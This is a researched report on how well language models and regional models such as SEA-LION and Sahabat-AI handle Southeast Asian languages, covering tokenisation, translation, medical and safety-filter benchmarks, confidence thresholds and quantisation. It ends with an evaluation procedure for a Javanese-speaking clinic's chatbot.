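| Indonesian | 65.4 / 65.9 | 70.8 / 73.1 |
| Malay | 58.0 / 62.1 | 68.7 / 73.3 |
| Tamil | 22.5 / 33.1 | 21.8 / 56.4 |
| Thai | 62.9 / 62.6 | 56.6 / 68.7 |
| Vietnamese | 60.7 / 64.9 | 55.3 / 70.4 |
| Average | 46.9 / 51.6 | 49.3 / 63.4 |

These are total scores on AI Singapore's own test suite, SEA-HELM. Burmese and Tamil account for over 60% of the larger model's average gain. AI Singapore reports improvement in all seven languages, but the smaller model's Thai score fell slightly.

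It is hard to tell which part of the training helped, because AI Singapore did not publish scores for the models after continued pretraining but before tuning. Two results suggest that much of the gain came from the teacher model and the tuning data. The larger model gained three times as much as the smaller one with less than a quarter as much continued pretraining (33.5 billion tokens against 150 billion), and Filipino improved at both sizes although the continued pretraining included no Filipino text.

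The gains were also much larger in understanding text than in producing it. The 120-billion-parameter model's score for understanding Tamil rose from 18 to 80, but its scores for producing text rose by only 2 points in Thai and 3 in Tamil, and fell by 5 in Filipino. The Indonesian scores for producing text are identical to those for conversation, so one set was probably copied by mistake. The report gives no scores for Javanese or English, so we can't tell whether the model got worse at English.

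### Models for one country

Some developers concentrate on a single country, as the Thai company SCB 10X does with Typhoon. In the tests of regional varieties, Typhoon mostly wrote Central Thai, but those tests don't show how much the specialisation improved its Central Thai.

In Indonesia, the technology company GoTo and the telecom operator Indosat have trained their Sahabat-AI models directly on regional languages. The first models came out in November 2024, and Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* describes them as built on SEA-LION. According to the model's documentation, NVIDIA's *gotocompany / gemma-2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-instruct*, the developers tuned the 9-billion-parameter version on about 448,000 examples in Indonesian, 129,000 in English, 98,000 in Sundanese and 96,000 in Javanese. Javanese therefore made up an eighth of the examples,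 whereas SEA-LION's tuning data has none. This addresses the shortage of Javanese tuning data more directly than any other remedy here, but how well it works depends on the quality of the examples.

A version with 70 billion parameters followed in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In October 2026 GoTo released a new model with 27 billion parameters for Indonesian and four regional languages. The announcement, The Jakarta Post's *GoTo unveils open-source local language AI model at Bali Tech Week* (2026), is sponsored content, so it is not independent evidence of the model's quality. For the earlier models, the best independent evidence on Javanese is Azmi and colleagues' finding that SahabatAI usually answered Javanese requests in Javanese. That is an advantage over the small open-weight models of 2024, but it does not show whether the Javanese was good.

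### Adding tokens for a language

Continued pretraining doesn't change the tokeniser, so a language that the tokeniser splits into many pieces remains expensive to process. Vocabulary expansion addresses this by adding new tokens to an existing model. The developer chooses which tokens to add, gives each one an embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model), and then briefly trains the model to use them. Most developers add the most frequent character sequences and set each new token's initial embedding to the average of the embeddings of the pieces it replaces.

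Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, instead look for words that the model has already learned to put together internally. For example, the name "Layla" enters their model as three tokens, *L*, *ay* and *la*. In the first layer, the second token's position represents "Lay", and by the fifth layer the last position represents the whole name.

To test whether the model has a usable internal representation of a name such as "Layla", the researchers copy the numbers at one position in one layer. They paste these over a placeholder in a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever the placeholder stands for. If the model writes "Layla", it has such a representation. The researchers then add the name as a token and convert the copied numbers into its initial embedding, using a conversion learned from existing tokens. An earlier method, Tokens2Words, added only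 whole words. Mehta and colleagues' version, FragMend, also adds parts of words, which can appear in many words that the small training sample doesn't contain.

The tests covered 14 languages, mainly with Qwen3 30B. Starting embeddings taken from inside the model scored about 20 points higher than simpler ones in several languages with non-Latin scripts. FragMend found two to three times as many tokens to add as Tokens2Words, and in Burmese this made the reduction in tokens up to three times as large. Compared with Tokens2Words, the extra reduction didn't lower accuracy in Hindi or Gujarati, but it lowered it slightly in Burmese. The tasks were topic classification and reading comprehension, so the results don't show whether the models wrote better.

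In languages with Latin scripts, averaging the pieces worked best and there were fewer tokens to save, so Indonesian, Javanese and Tagalog would probably gain little. The study did not include Thai. The closest comparison is Hindi, which also has plenty of text and a non-Latin script. High-resource languages of this kind mostly kept their accuracy as the vocabulary grew.

AI Singapore describes tokenisation as a "fundamental bottleneck" for SEA-LION, because Nemotron's tokeniser uses about five times as many tokens for Tamil, Khmer and Lao as an earlier SEA-LION tokeniser did. But the 120-billion-parameter model improved more in Tamil than in any other language, with the tokeniser unchanged. The inefficient tokeniser makes the model more expensive to train and use in Tamil, but it didn't stop the model from learning a great deal of the language.

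### Writing new text from a dictionary

The smallest languages have hardly any text for continued pretraining, but many have a dictionary. Word lists exist for about 70% of the world's languages, while Wikipedia and the Common Crawl web archive have text in only about 4%. Sinanta and colleagues therefore tested prompts that included dictionary words, hoping eventually to produce training text.

Their program picks a topic, such as food or travel, and draws 300 words from the dictionary. Thirty come from the 500 most common words and the rest from less common ones related to the topic. The prompt also includes three texts by a native speaker, each with the list of words the speaker was given, to show the model that it doesn't have to use every word. The model then reasons about the material and writes a sentence or paragraph.

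Paragraph ratings showed that this made the writing more fluent in Minangkabau, Acehnese and Hitu but less fluent in Javanese and Vietnamese. Vietnamese ratings fell most, from 4.72 to 3.54 out of 5. The dialect mismatch probably explains part of the fall in Javanese, but the annotators found a different fault in the Vietnamese dictionary. Some of its words were correct but rare in everyday speech, and it lacked more familiar alternatives. It therefore steered models towards rare words when they could already produce the common ones.

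The program's method of estimating word frequency may have added to the problem in Javanese. It gives each word the frequency of its English translation, so *mangan*, *nedha* and *dhahar*, which all mean "eat" at different speech levels, would count as equally common. A model could easily receive words from several levels in the same list. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The dictionary did make the texts more varied. In Javanese paragraphs, the score for varied wording rose from 0.24 to 0.47. Variety is useful in training text because a model learns little from thousands of similar sentences. But nobody has yet trained a model on these texts, so their value as a remedy for scarce data is unproven.

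### Going through English

A simpler remedy, which needs no training, is to translate the user's question into English, have the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. This helps when a model is much better at English than at the user's language and the question has the same answer everywhere. In Romanou and colleagues' exams, translation into English added 16 points to Llama 3.1 8B's score on such questions.

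However, that gain depends on good translation. GPT-5.5 translated the questions, and anyone with access to it could ask it for the answers directly. The method makes more sense with a cheap, specialised translation system, but that system's mistakes would reduce the gain.

Translation lowered the best models' scores, most of all on facts recorded mainly in local sources. Translation errors explain part of that drop, but they are also a drawback of the method. A fact may also have appeared in the model's training data only under its local name.

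Translating through English also loses register. A Javanese woman might respectfully ask her father *Bapak sampun dhahar?* In English this becomes "Have you eaten?", and a translator who sees only the English could turn it back into *Kowe wis mangan?*, which is how she would ask a close friend. To prevent this, the program would have to pass on who is speaking to whom, as well as the words.

Companies can also use English for only part of a task. The customer service agents did better when the company's own material stayed in English, so a shop in Bangkok whose rules are already in English may do best not to translate them.

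### Local preferences and local sources

A model tuned on translated English examples learns what English speakers like in an answer. Examples and preferences from native speakers should correct this, and would be the natural way to teach a model when to use *po* or krama. SEA-LION's tuning data includes examples that Ng and colleagues collected from Southeast Asian speakers. In the Gemma version, preference training raised the Thai chat score from 65.0 to 73.5 and the Vietnamese score from 64.5 to 73.7, but lowered the Thai score for following instructions from 82 to 78.

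Those results can't show what native writing contributed, because Ng and colleagues did not compare it with machine-written data. The training also encouraged longer answers, and the AI judge that scored the chats may have rated them higher just for their length. A fair test would be to tune two copies of one model, one on native speakers' preferences and one on translated preferences, and have other native speakers compare the answers.

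A cheaper way to supply missing facts is to search local sources and add the results to the question, which also lets developers update the facts without retraining the model. Kartiyasa and colleagues raised Sailor2's score on Indonesian culture by 6 points this way. But a search can only find facts that someone has written down, and much of what is written about Java is in Indonesian. Documents in another language can lead a chatbot to answer in that language, so a search that supplies the right facts might also make it more likely to answer in Indonesian when the question was asked in Javanese.

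### Are regional models worth building?

One side of this dispute holds that general models improve so fast that they overtake regional ones. Ng and colleagues' tests already provided evidence for this. The ordinary Gemma 2 9B easily beat two regional models of similar size, Sailor2 and SeaLLMs, on the language tasks in Indonesian and Thai. Sailor2 kept up only in chat.

The 2026 scores are closer. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model*, AI Singapore said that the Qwen-based version 4 of Sea-Lion had ranked first on SEA-HELM among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. By April 2026, it led Qwen 3 Next, a general model more than twice its size, by 0.1 points.

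The newest small SEA-LION compares less well. It scored 65.9 in Indonesian and 61.8 in Filipino, while Gemma 3 27B, an older general model, scored 64.1 and 67.7 in the spring. AI Singapore may have changed the tests in between, so differences of a few points mean little, but the scores show no clear regional advantage in these two languages. SEA-LION should be cheaper to run because its design, which comes from NVIDIA, uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time.

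In his opening remarks at the SEA-LION Summit 2025, Tan Kiat How said that AI Singapore's SEA-LION is "grounded in regional context" and is not a frontier model competing on global leaderboards (Tan, 2025). In GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, Mark Pereira of AI Singapore described its main role as giving global models regional nuance. On this view, a better general model is a better starting point, and SEA-LION has changed its base models from Llama and Gemma to Qwen and Nemotron. Each version still has to outperform the unmodified model it is built on, and in Indonesian the margin is now small.

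Supporters also point to cost. Google DeepMind explains that AI Singapore chose the 9-billion-parameter Gemma because many places in the region can't easily run larger models. GoTo similarly says its 70-billion-parameter model needs fewer chips than many large models. It also told DealStreetAsia, in *Indonesia’s GoTo, Indosat launch updated version of AI model Sahabat-AI*, that Sahabat-AI had increased the share of food searches that end in an order. Lower computing needs are a good reason to use a smaller model, but a general model of the same size costs about the same to run, so regional training is worth its cost only if it produces better answers.

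Control over data is a stronger reason for some users. Indonesia's planning ministry runs an internal language model to keep government data secure, as Liputan6's *Demi Kedaulatan Data, Bappenas Pakai AI Internal untuk Perencanaan* (2026) reported in December. The government also counts local models among the foundations of what it calls AI sovereignty, according to Antara News' *Indonesia seeks AI sovereignty through local models, digital talent* (2026), and Indosat's chief executive told FutureCIO that Sahabat-AI was "a national asset". But a ministry can keep control of its data by running any open-weight model on its own servers, including an American or Chinese one. A country that trains its own model also gains people who know how to do it, and some protection if foreign companies stop releasing theirs.

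The case for regional models is strongest in languages that general developers neglect. Scores in Burmese and Tamil rose far more than in Indonesian, although the Burmese score, 31, is still poor. GoTo lists Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese and Batak as supported languages for its 70-billion-parameter models, while most open-weight developers tune for none of them. But general models can become good at a neglected language before regional models do. Native speakers gave Gemini 3.5 Flash's Minangkabau sentences close to full marks, and Minangkabau is not on GoTo's list.

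## What do the gaps mean for people who deploy or use assistants?

The consequences of these gaps depend on how an assistant is used. A clumsy birthday message in Javanese causes a little embarrassment, but a misleading answer about a medicine can injure someone. If a company's software handles fewer Javanese requests automatically, Javanese speakers will wait longer for help. Most of the evidence on these consequences dates from 2026 and covers only one or two of the four languages compared here.

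### Medical questions

*HealMed* tested fourteen models on the same 1,000 medical items in English and eight other languages, including Thai. Software translated the items, and two bilingual medical experts corrected each translation. The models answered exam questions and judged whether one clinical statement followed from another. The paper classed Thai, Swahili and Zulu as lower-resource languages and the other six as higher-resource.

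The five closed models averaged between 79% and 84% in the lower-resource languages, at most 5.5 points below their averages in the six higher-resource languages. None of the other models averaged more than 60%. Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on was the best of them overall, but scored 21.7 points lower in the lower-resource languages than in the other six.

These group averages are misleading for Thai. The next table gives four models' average scores on the four sets of exam questions.

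| Model | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 87% | 87% | 87% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 83% | 83% | 66% | 28% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 80% | 70% | 59% | 33% |
| MediPhi (medical) | 60% | 37% | 24% | 17% |

On these questions, Qwen did as well in Thai as in English, and its low average for lower-resource languages came from Swahili and Zulu. A hospital in Bangkok that rejected Qwen because of that average would be relying mostly on evidence about African languages. Across all 14 models and both kinds of task, Thai scores were 5.9 points below English, about the same drop as in Japanese and Chinese. MediPhi, a small model specialised for medicine, scored about 40% lower in Thai than in English, so medical training does not replace training in the language.

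Thai patients have more reason to worry about answers that models write themselves. Ten of the models also answered open questions, and an AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as completeness and safety. The judge scored 10% of answers below 3 in English, 23% in Thai, 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. It found problems with medical terms in half the Swahili answers.

AI judges often overrate answers in languages that AI handles less well, but this one did well in Thai. Medical experts scored 45 of the Thai answers, and their average was within 0.01 points of the judge's. The higher failure rate in Thai is therefore probably real for these ten models as a group. It may not apply to the best ones, since GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash scored as well in the lower-resource languages as in the others.

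A hospital running its own test should not rely on unchecked translations. The experts' corrections changed accuracy in Thai by an average of 4.9 points, up or down, nearly as much as the gap between Thai and English. The right wording also depends on the reader. A Thai clinician told the researchers that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation, and that spelling long names in Thai letters can make them harder to recognise. A chatbot for Thai doctors should therefore keep some English terms that a patient might not understand.

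### Automated decisions

Companies also use language models to sort requests into categories such as complaints, refunds and changes of address. A common safeguard is a confidence threshold. If the model gives its top choice a probability of at least 0.9, the software acts on it. Otherwise, a member of staff handles the request.

In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (October 2026), Yao, Zhou and colleagues tested whether one confidence threshold works equally well in 51 languages. They sent 1,000 short voice-assistant requests to three commercial decision services, which had to choose among 59 possible intentions. For one request, to tell the time, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the correct intention in both languages compared, but gave it a probability of 0.98 in English and 0.30 in Javanese. With a threshold of 0.9, the software would answer the English speaker at once and send the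 Javanese speaker to a person.

The table shows the share of requests that passed the threshold. For the last column, GPT-5.4 mini first translated the Javanese requests into English.

| Service | English | Javanese | Javanese, translated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 59% | 27% | 57% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75% | 47% | 73% |
| Perplexity Decider | 78% | 55% | 76% |

All 50 other languages had a lower share than English on all three services. Lower accuracy explains only part of the gap. Among requests that a service got right in both languages, the English version passed more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points depending on the service. For Javanese on gpt-6-luna, the difference was 37 points.

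If a company received 10,000 requests in each language, gpt-6-luna would leave about 4,100 of the English requests and 7,300 of the Javanese ones for staff to handle. The threshold protects Javanese speakers from wrong decisions. The model was wrong on about 8% of the Javanese requests that passed the threshold, compared with 5% in English, but so few Javanese requests passed that only about 2% of the total led to a wrong automatic action, compared with 3% in English. Javanese speakers mainly lose time, and the company pays for more staff.

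Staff would spend much of that time on requests the model had already understood. The share of these is

accuracy − share handled × (1 − error rate among those handled)

In a smaller trial with 150 requests per language, gpt-6-luna understood 64% of the Javanese requests and handled 24% itself, getting 3% of those wrong. About 41% of all Javanese requests therefore went to a person even though the model's choice was correct (64 − 24 × 0.97), compared with about 24% for English.

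Lowering the threshold for Javanese would help only if the extra automatic decisions were accurate enough. Yao and colleagues gave each language its own threshold, set so that about 5% of the automatic decisions would be wrong. The share of requests the services handled automatically was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than in the average other language. So outside English, the probabilities are also a poorer guide to which answers are right.

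Translating requests into English nearly closed the gap at the 0.9 threshold, leaving 0.8 to 1.4 points. The test may overstate the benefit of translation, because all the requests were originally in English and 18% of the translations reproduced the original wording. But the gap also shrank when the researchers excluded those translations. With the 5% error target, English still led by 7 to 14 points after translation.

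Translation worked less well in *Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well a decision service called Jev identified sentiment and emotion in Indonesia's regional languages. Translating the sentences into Indonesian first with a small open-weight model lowered Jev's accuracy in 6 of 13 tests and clearly helped only in Buginese, the language Jev handled worst. Human-written Indonesian versions of the same sentences never lowered accuracy, so the model's poor translations probably caused the drops. A company should compare results with and without its own translator before adding one.

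Fadli and colleagues also found a problem with reusing an Indonesian threshold for regional languages. On average, Jev's probabilities matched how often it was right about as well in those languages as in Indonesian, but they were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In an extreme case, a model could give every answer a probability of 0.8 and be right 80% of the time. Its probabilities would be exactly right on average but wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Jev's probabilities were much more useful than that, but the same threshold would catch fewer of its mistakes in the regional languages.

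### Small models on phones

A model that runs on a phone works without an internet connection and keeps messages private, but it has to fit into the phone's memory. Developers therefore compress models by storing each parameter less precisely, which is called quantisation. A parameter usually takes 16 bits. Storing it in 4 bits means rounding it to the nearest of only 16 values, which shrinks a model with 4 billion parameters from about 8 gigabytes to a little over 2.

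*The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) tested four small open-weight models before and after this kind of compression, using ten-option exam questions in eight languages. The table shows some of the percentages of correct answers.

| Model | English | Arabic | Russian | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 57.3 / 52.4 | 36.9 / 36.2 | 51.4 / 44.7 | 35.9 / 30.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.5 / 61.2 | 48.6 / 37.2 | 58.5 / 52.9 | 49.2 / 42.0 |
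| Qwen 3.5 2B | 50.3 / 44.9 | 34.7 / 27.2 | 23.6 / 7.5 | 11.1 / 1.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 66.0 / 66.2 | 55.4 / 52.7 | 61.2 / 62.8 | 29.9 / 23.0 |

In three of the four models, the other seven languages lost more points on average than English. The exception was the smaller Gemma, where English lost 4.9 points and the others lost an average of 3.0. Swahili lost more than English in every model, but otherwise the languages with the largest losses varied by model. Arabic, for example, lost 11.4 points in one Gemma model and less than 1 in the other.

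The lowest scores are hard to interpret. Random guessing would score 10%, so a compressed model that scores 7.5% in Russian must often be failing to name a valid option. Soualhi confirmed this from the models' outputs and interprets it as a collapse of the model's internal representations, but some models may only have lost the ability to follow the answer format. Soualhi also turned off the models' reasoning, and leaving it on might have recovered some of the loss.

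The study includes no Southeast Asian language and no free-form writing, so it can't show how compression affects a chatbot's Javanese. But it does show that a small loss in English doesn't guarantee a small loss in other languages. Someone building a phone app for people in Java should test the compressed model in Javanese, even if the full model has already passed.

### Safety filters

Many assistants use a separate model as a safety filter, which estimates whether a request or an answer is harmful. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as filters and four commercial filtering services. The test has 21,640 items in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, including Indonesian, Thai and Tagalog. Native speakers wrote or checked every item.

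The researchers scored the filters on how well they ranked harmful items above harmless ones, where 100 is perfect. On general safety topics, the filters averaged 5.7 points lower in the regional languages than in English, with the worst results in Tamil and Burmese. The filters did well on requests that mentioned local festivals or public figures, as long as the intention was clear. When judging a request required knowledge of a local taboo or social norm, scores fell by about 36 points. They fell just as far in English, so the filters lacked cultural knowledge as well as language skill.

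The 36-point drop probably overstates the problem. On this measure, a filter that guesses scores the same as the share of harmful items, and that share seems to be lower in the set about taboos and norms. The scores for judging answers, where the researchers counted doubtful items as harmful, fell by only 21 points.

A filter that doesn't account for local norms may allow a false story that could inflame a religious dispute, or block a harmless question about a custom. Local people don't always agree on the right decision. The researchers' Thai annotators disagreed about whether criticism of the royal family was safe, although insulting the family can have legal consequences. The researchers labelled items without a clear majority "sensitive". The three filters they examined in detail usually scored these items as clearly safe or clearly harmful, so a company can't count on a confidence threshold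 to pass them to a human moderator.

An instruction to consider the country's norms raised SEA-LION's score on culturally specific requests by 7.3 points in the regional languages but slightly lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Tasawong and colleagues attribute the gain to SEA-LION's training on regional text. That is plausible, but SEA-LION is the only regional model in the comparison. *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes a more direct approach, a filter trained on culturally grounded examples in eight languages, including Indonesian, Tagalog and Thai, but neither project covers Javanese.

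### Does language keep people from using AI?

Countries whose main language has little digital text also tend to be poorer and have worse internet access, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of language on AI use. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. But 90.1% of people in the North have internet access, and only 65.7% in the South do. Dividing use by access gives roughly 30.5% and 23.4%, so adjusting for internet access alone reduces the gap from 12 percentage points to about 7.

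*Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) did a similar calculation for 15 economies with very low internet access. Among people who were online there, an average of 23% used AI, compared with 20% in other countries. Language may still matter despite these figures, because people who are online in a poorly connected country are probably richer and better educated than their neighbours. English is also the official language of Zambia, where 34% of connected people used AI, so many of them may not need a chatbot that works in a local language.

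*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compares 147 economies in the most direct attempt to isolate the effect of language on AI use. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose dominant language was low-resource, against 21.3% in other countries. The researchers adjusted for income per person, electricity, internet access and age, which left a difference of about 2.1 percentage points. Without that remaining difference, use in the low-resource group would be about a fifth higher, but this would close less than a fifth of the original gap.

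The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.8 points, and two of the four statistical methods gave ranges that just include zero. The analysis also did not adjust for education or knowledge of English, which could explain some of the effect it attributes to language. It assigns each country a single language and treats Indonesia as speaking Indonesian, which it classes as having a moderate amount of text, so it can't show whether Javanese speakers there use AI less than their neighbours.

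The share of people using AI rose by 36% in Thailand and by about 25% in Vietnam and Cambodia between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Microsoft attributes Asia's growth partly to models' better command of local languages. That may be true, but the test it cites as evidence of this improvement covers Indonesian and not Thai, and Indonesia is not among the 15 fastest-growing countries. El Salvador is among them, although chatbots already wrote good Spanish.

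Some people who do use chatbots write to them in English. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the estimated share of the population that knows English. Very few conversations were in languages in which models scored badly on tests. Bilingual people may have chosen English because it worked better, or English speakers may have been the first to try the chatbot. The data can't separate these explanations, and models have improved a great deal since. Still, a company that finds few Javanese messages in its records should not conclude that nobody wants to write in Javanese.

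Bilingual users can easily check an important answer by asking the same question in both languages. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but both may be wrong even if they agree.

### A procedure for deployers

Suppose a clinic in Surabaya, in East Java, wants a chatbot to book appointments and answer simple questions in Indonesian and Javanese. The clinic should first decide what the chatbot has to do in each language, because it has many more models to choose from if the chatbot only needs to understand Javanese, not write it.

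Deployers should then choose a model for each language separately, and consider any regional model that supports it. A well-known brand doesn't guarantee quality. In Fadli and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 was 7 to 14 percentage points more accurate than Jev, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate than Jev on both sentiment tests. Opus cost about $10 per thousand decisions and Jev less than two cents. That difference comes to about $10 a month for a clinic with a thousand messages a month, but about $10,000 a day for a company with a million messages a day. Such a company could use a cheap model for most requests and a second model for those where the first has the lowest confidence. When Fadli and colleagues passed the 30% of Jev's emotion decisions with the lowest confidence to a small model trained on local data, the combination did better than either model alone. Deployers should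 also budget for the extra tokens needed in languages such as Thai.

Next, native speakers should rate the chatbot's answers without knowing which model wrote them. For this clinic, the raters should come from East Java so that they speak the patients' dialect. Some should be old enough to expect krama from a receptionist, and they should score the speech level separately from fluency. AI judges can flag very bad answers but can't replace these raters.

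The number of dialogues to rate depends on how small a difference the clinic needs to detect. Suppose it wants to know whether a model update has made the Javanese worse. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where n is the number of dialogues in each group, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist. On a scale from 1 to 3, take a standard deviation of 0.7 and a fall of half a point:

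n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.25 ≈ 31

The clinic therefore needs about 31 dialogues from the old version and 31 from the new one. It would need about 123 of each to detect a fall of a quarter of a point. The ratings have to be independent, so if three people rate one dialogue, the clinic should average their scores and count them as one rating. The same people should rate both versions, in mixed order.

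Average scores are not enough where a single bad answer could hurt someone. If none of 31 answers contains dangerous advice, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be about 9%. If all of 300 answers are safe, the rate is unlikely to be above 1%. A clinic that can't pay medical experts to read several hundred Javanese answers should limit the chatbot to bookings and send medical questions to a nurse.

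The raters should also mark each answer as Javanese, Indonesian or mixed, because automatic checks don't reliably tell the two languages apart. If the chatbot will search the clinic's Indonesian documents, the test should include them, because they could make the chatbot use more Indonesian in its answers.

If the software acts on some requests automatically, each language needs its own threshold for doing so, based on real requests that staff have labelled with the right answer. A few dozen labelled requests are not enough. When Yao and colleagues set thresholds from about 80 per language, the error rate on new requests exceeded the 5% limit in nearly half of the trials.

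A stricter method is to accept a threshold only if the clinic can be 90% confident that no more than 5% of the handled requests are wrong. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the clinic needs at least 45 handled requests without a mistake, because if 5% were wrong, the chance of getting 45 correct in a row would be just under 10%. If 59% of English requests pass the threshold, about 76 labelled requests will include 45 that pass. If only 27% of Javanese requests pass, the clinic needs about 167, and a single mistake raises both numbers. In practice it usually takes more labels. With 300 per language, Yao and colleagues could approve a threshold this way in 63% of trials for Microsoft's service and 55% for Perplexity's. For gpt-6-luna, they could do so in only 18% of trials, even with 500 labels. Until the clinic has enough labels, staff should check the Javanese requests, and the clinic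 should record how long patients wait in each language.

Finally, the clinic should tell patients which languages the chatbot supports and how. "You can write in Javanese or Indonesian, and replies will be in Indonesian" is more useful than promising full support for Javanese when the chatbot can't provide it. The clinic should record the model version, dialect and date of each test, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes, since a newer model can be worse in some languages.
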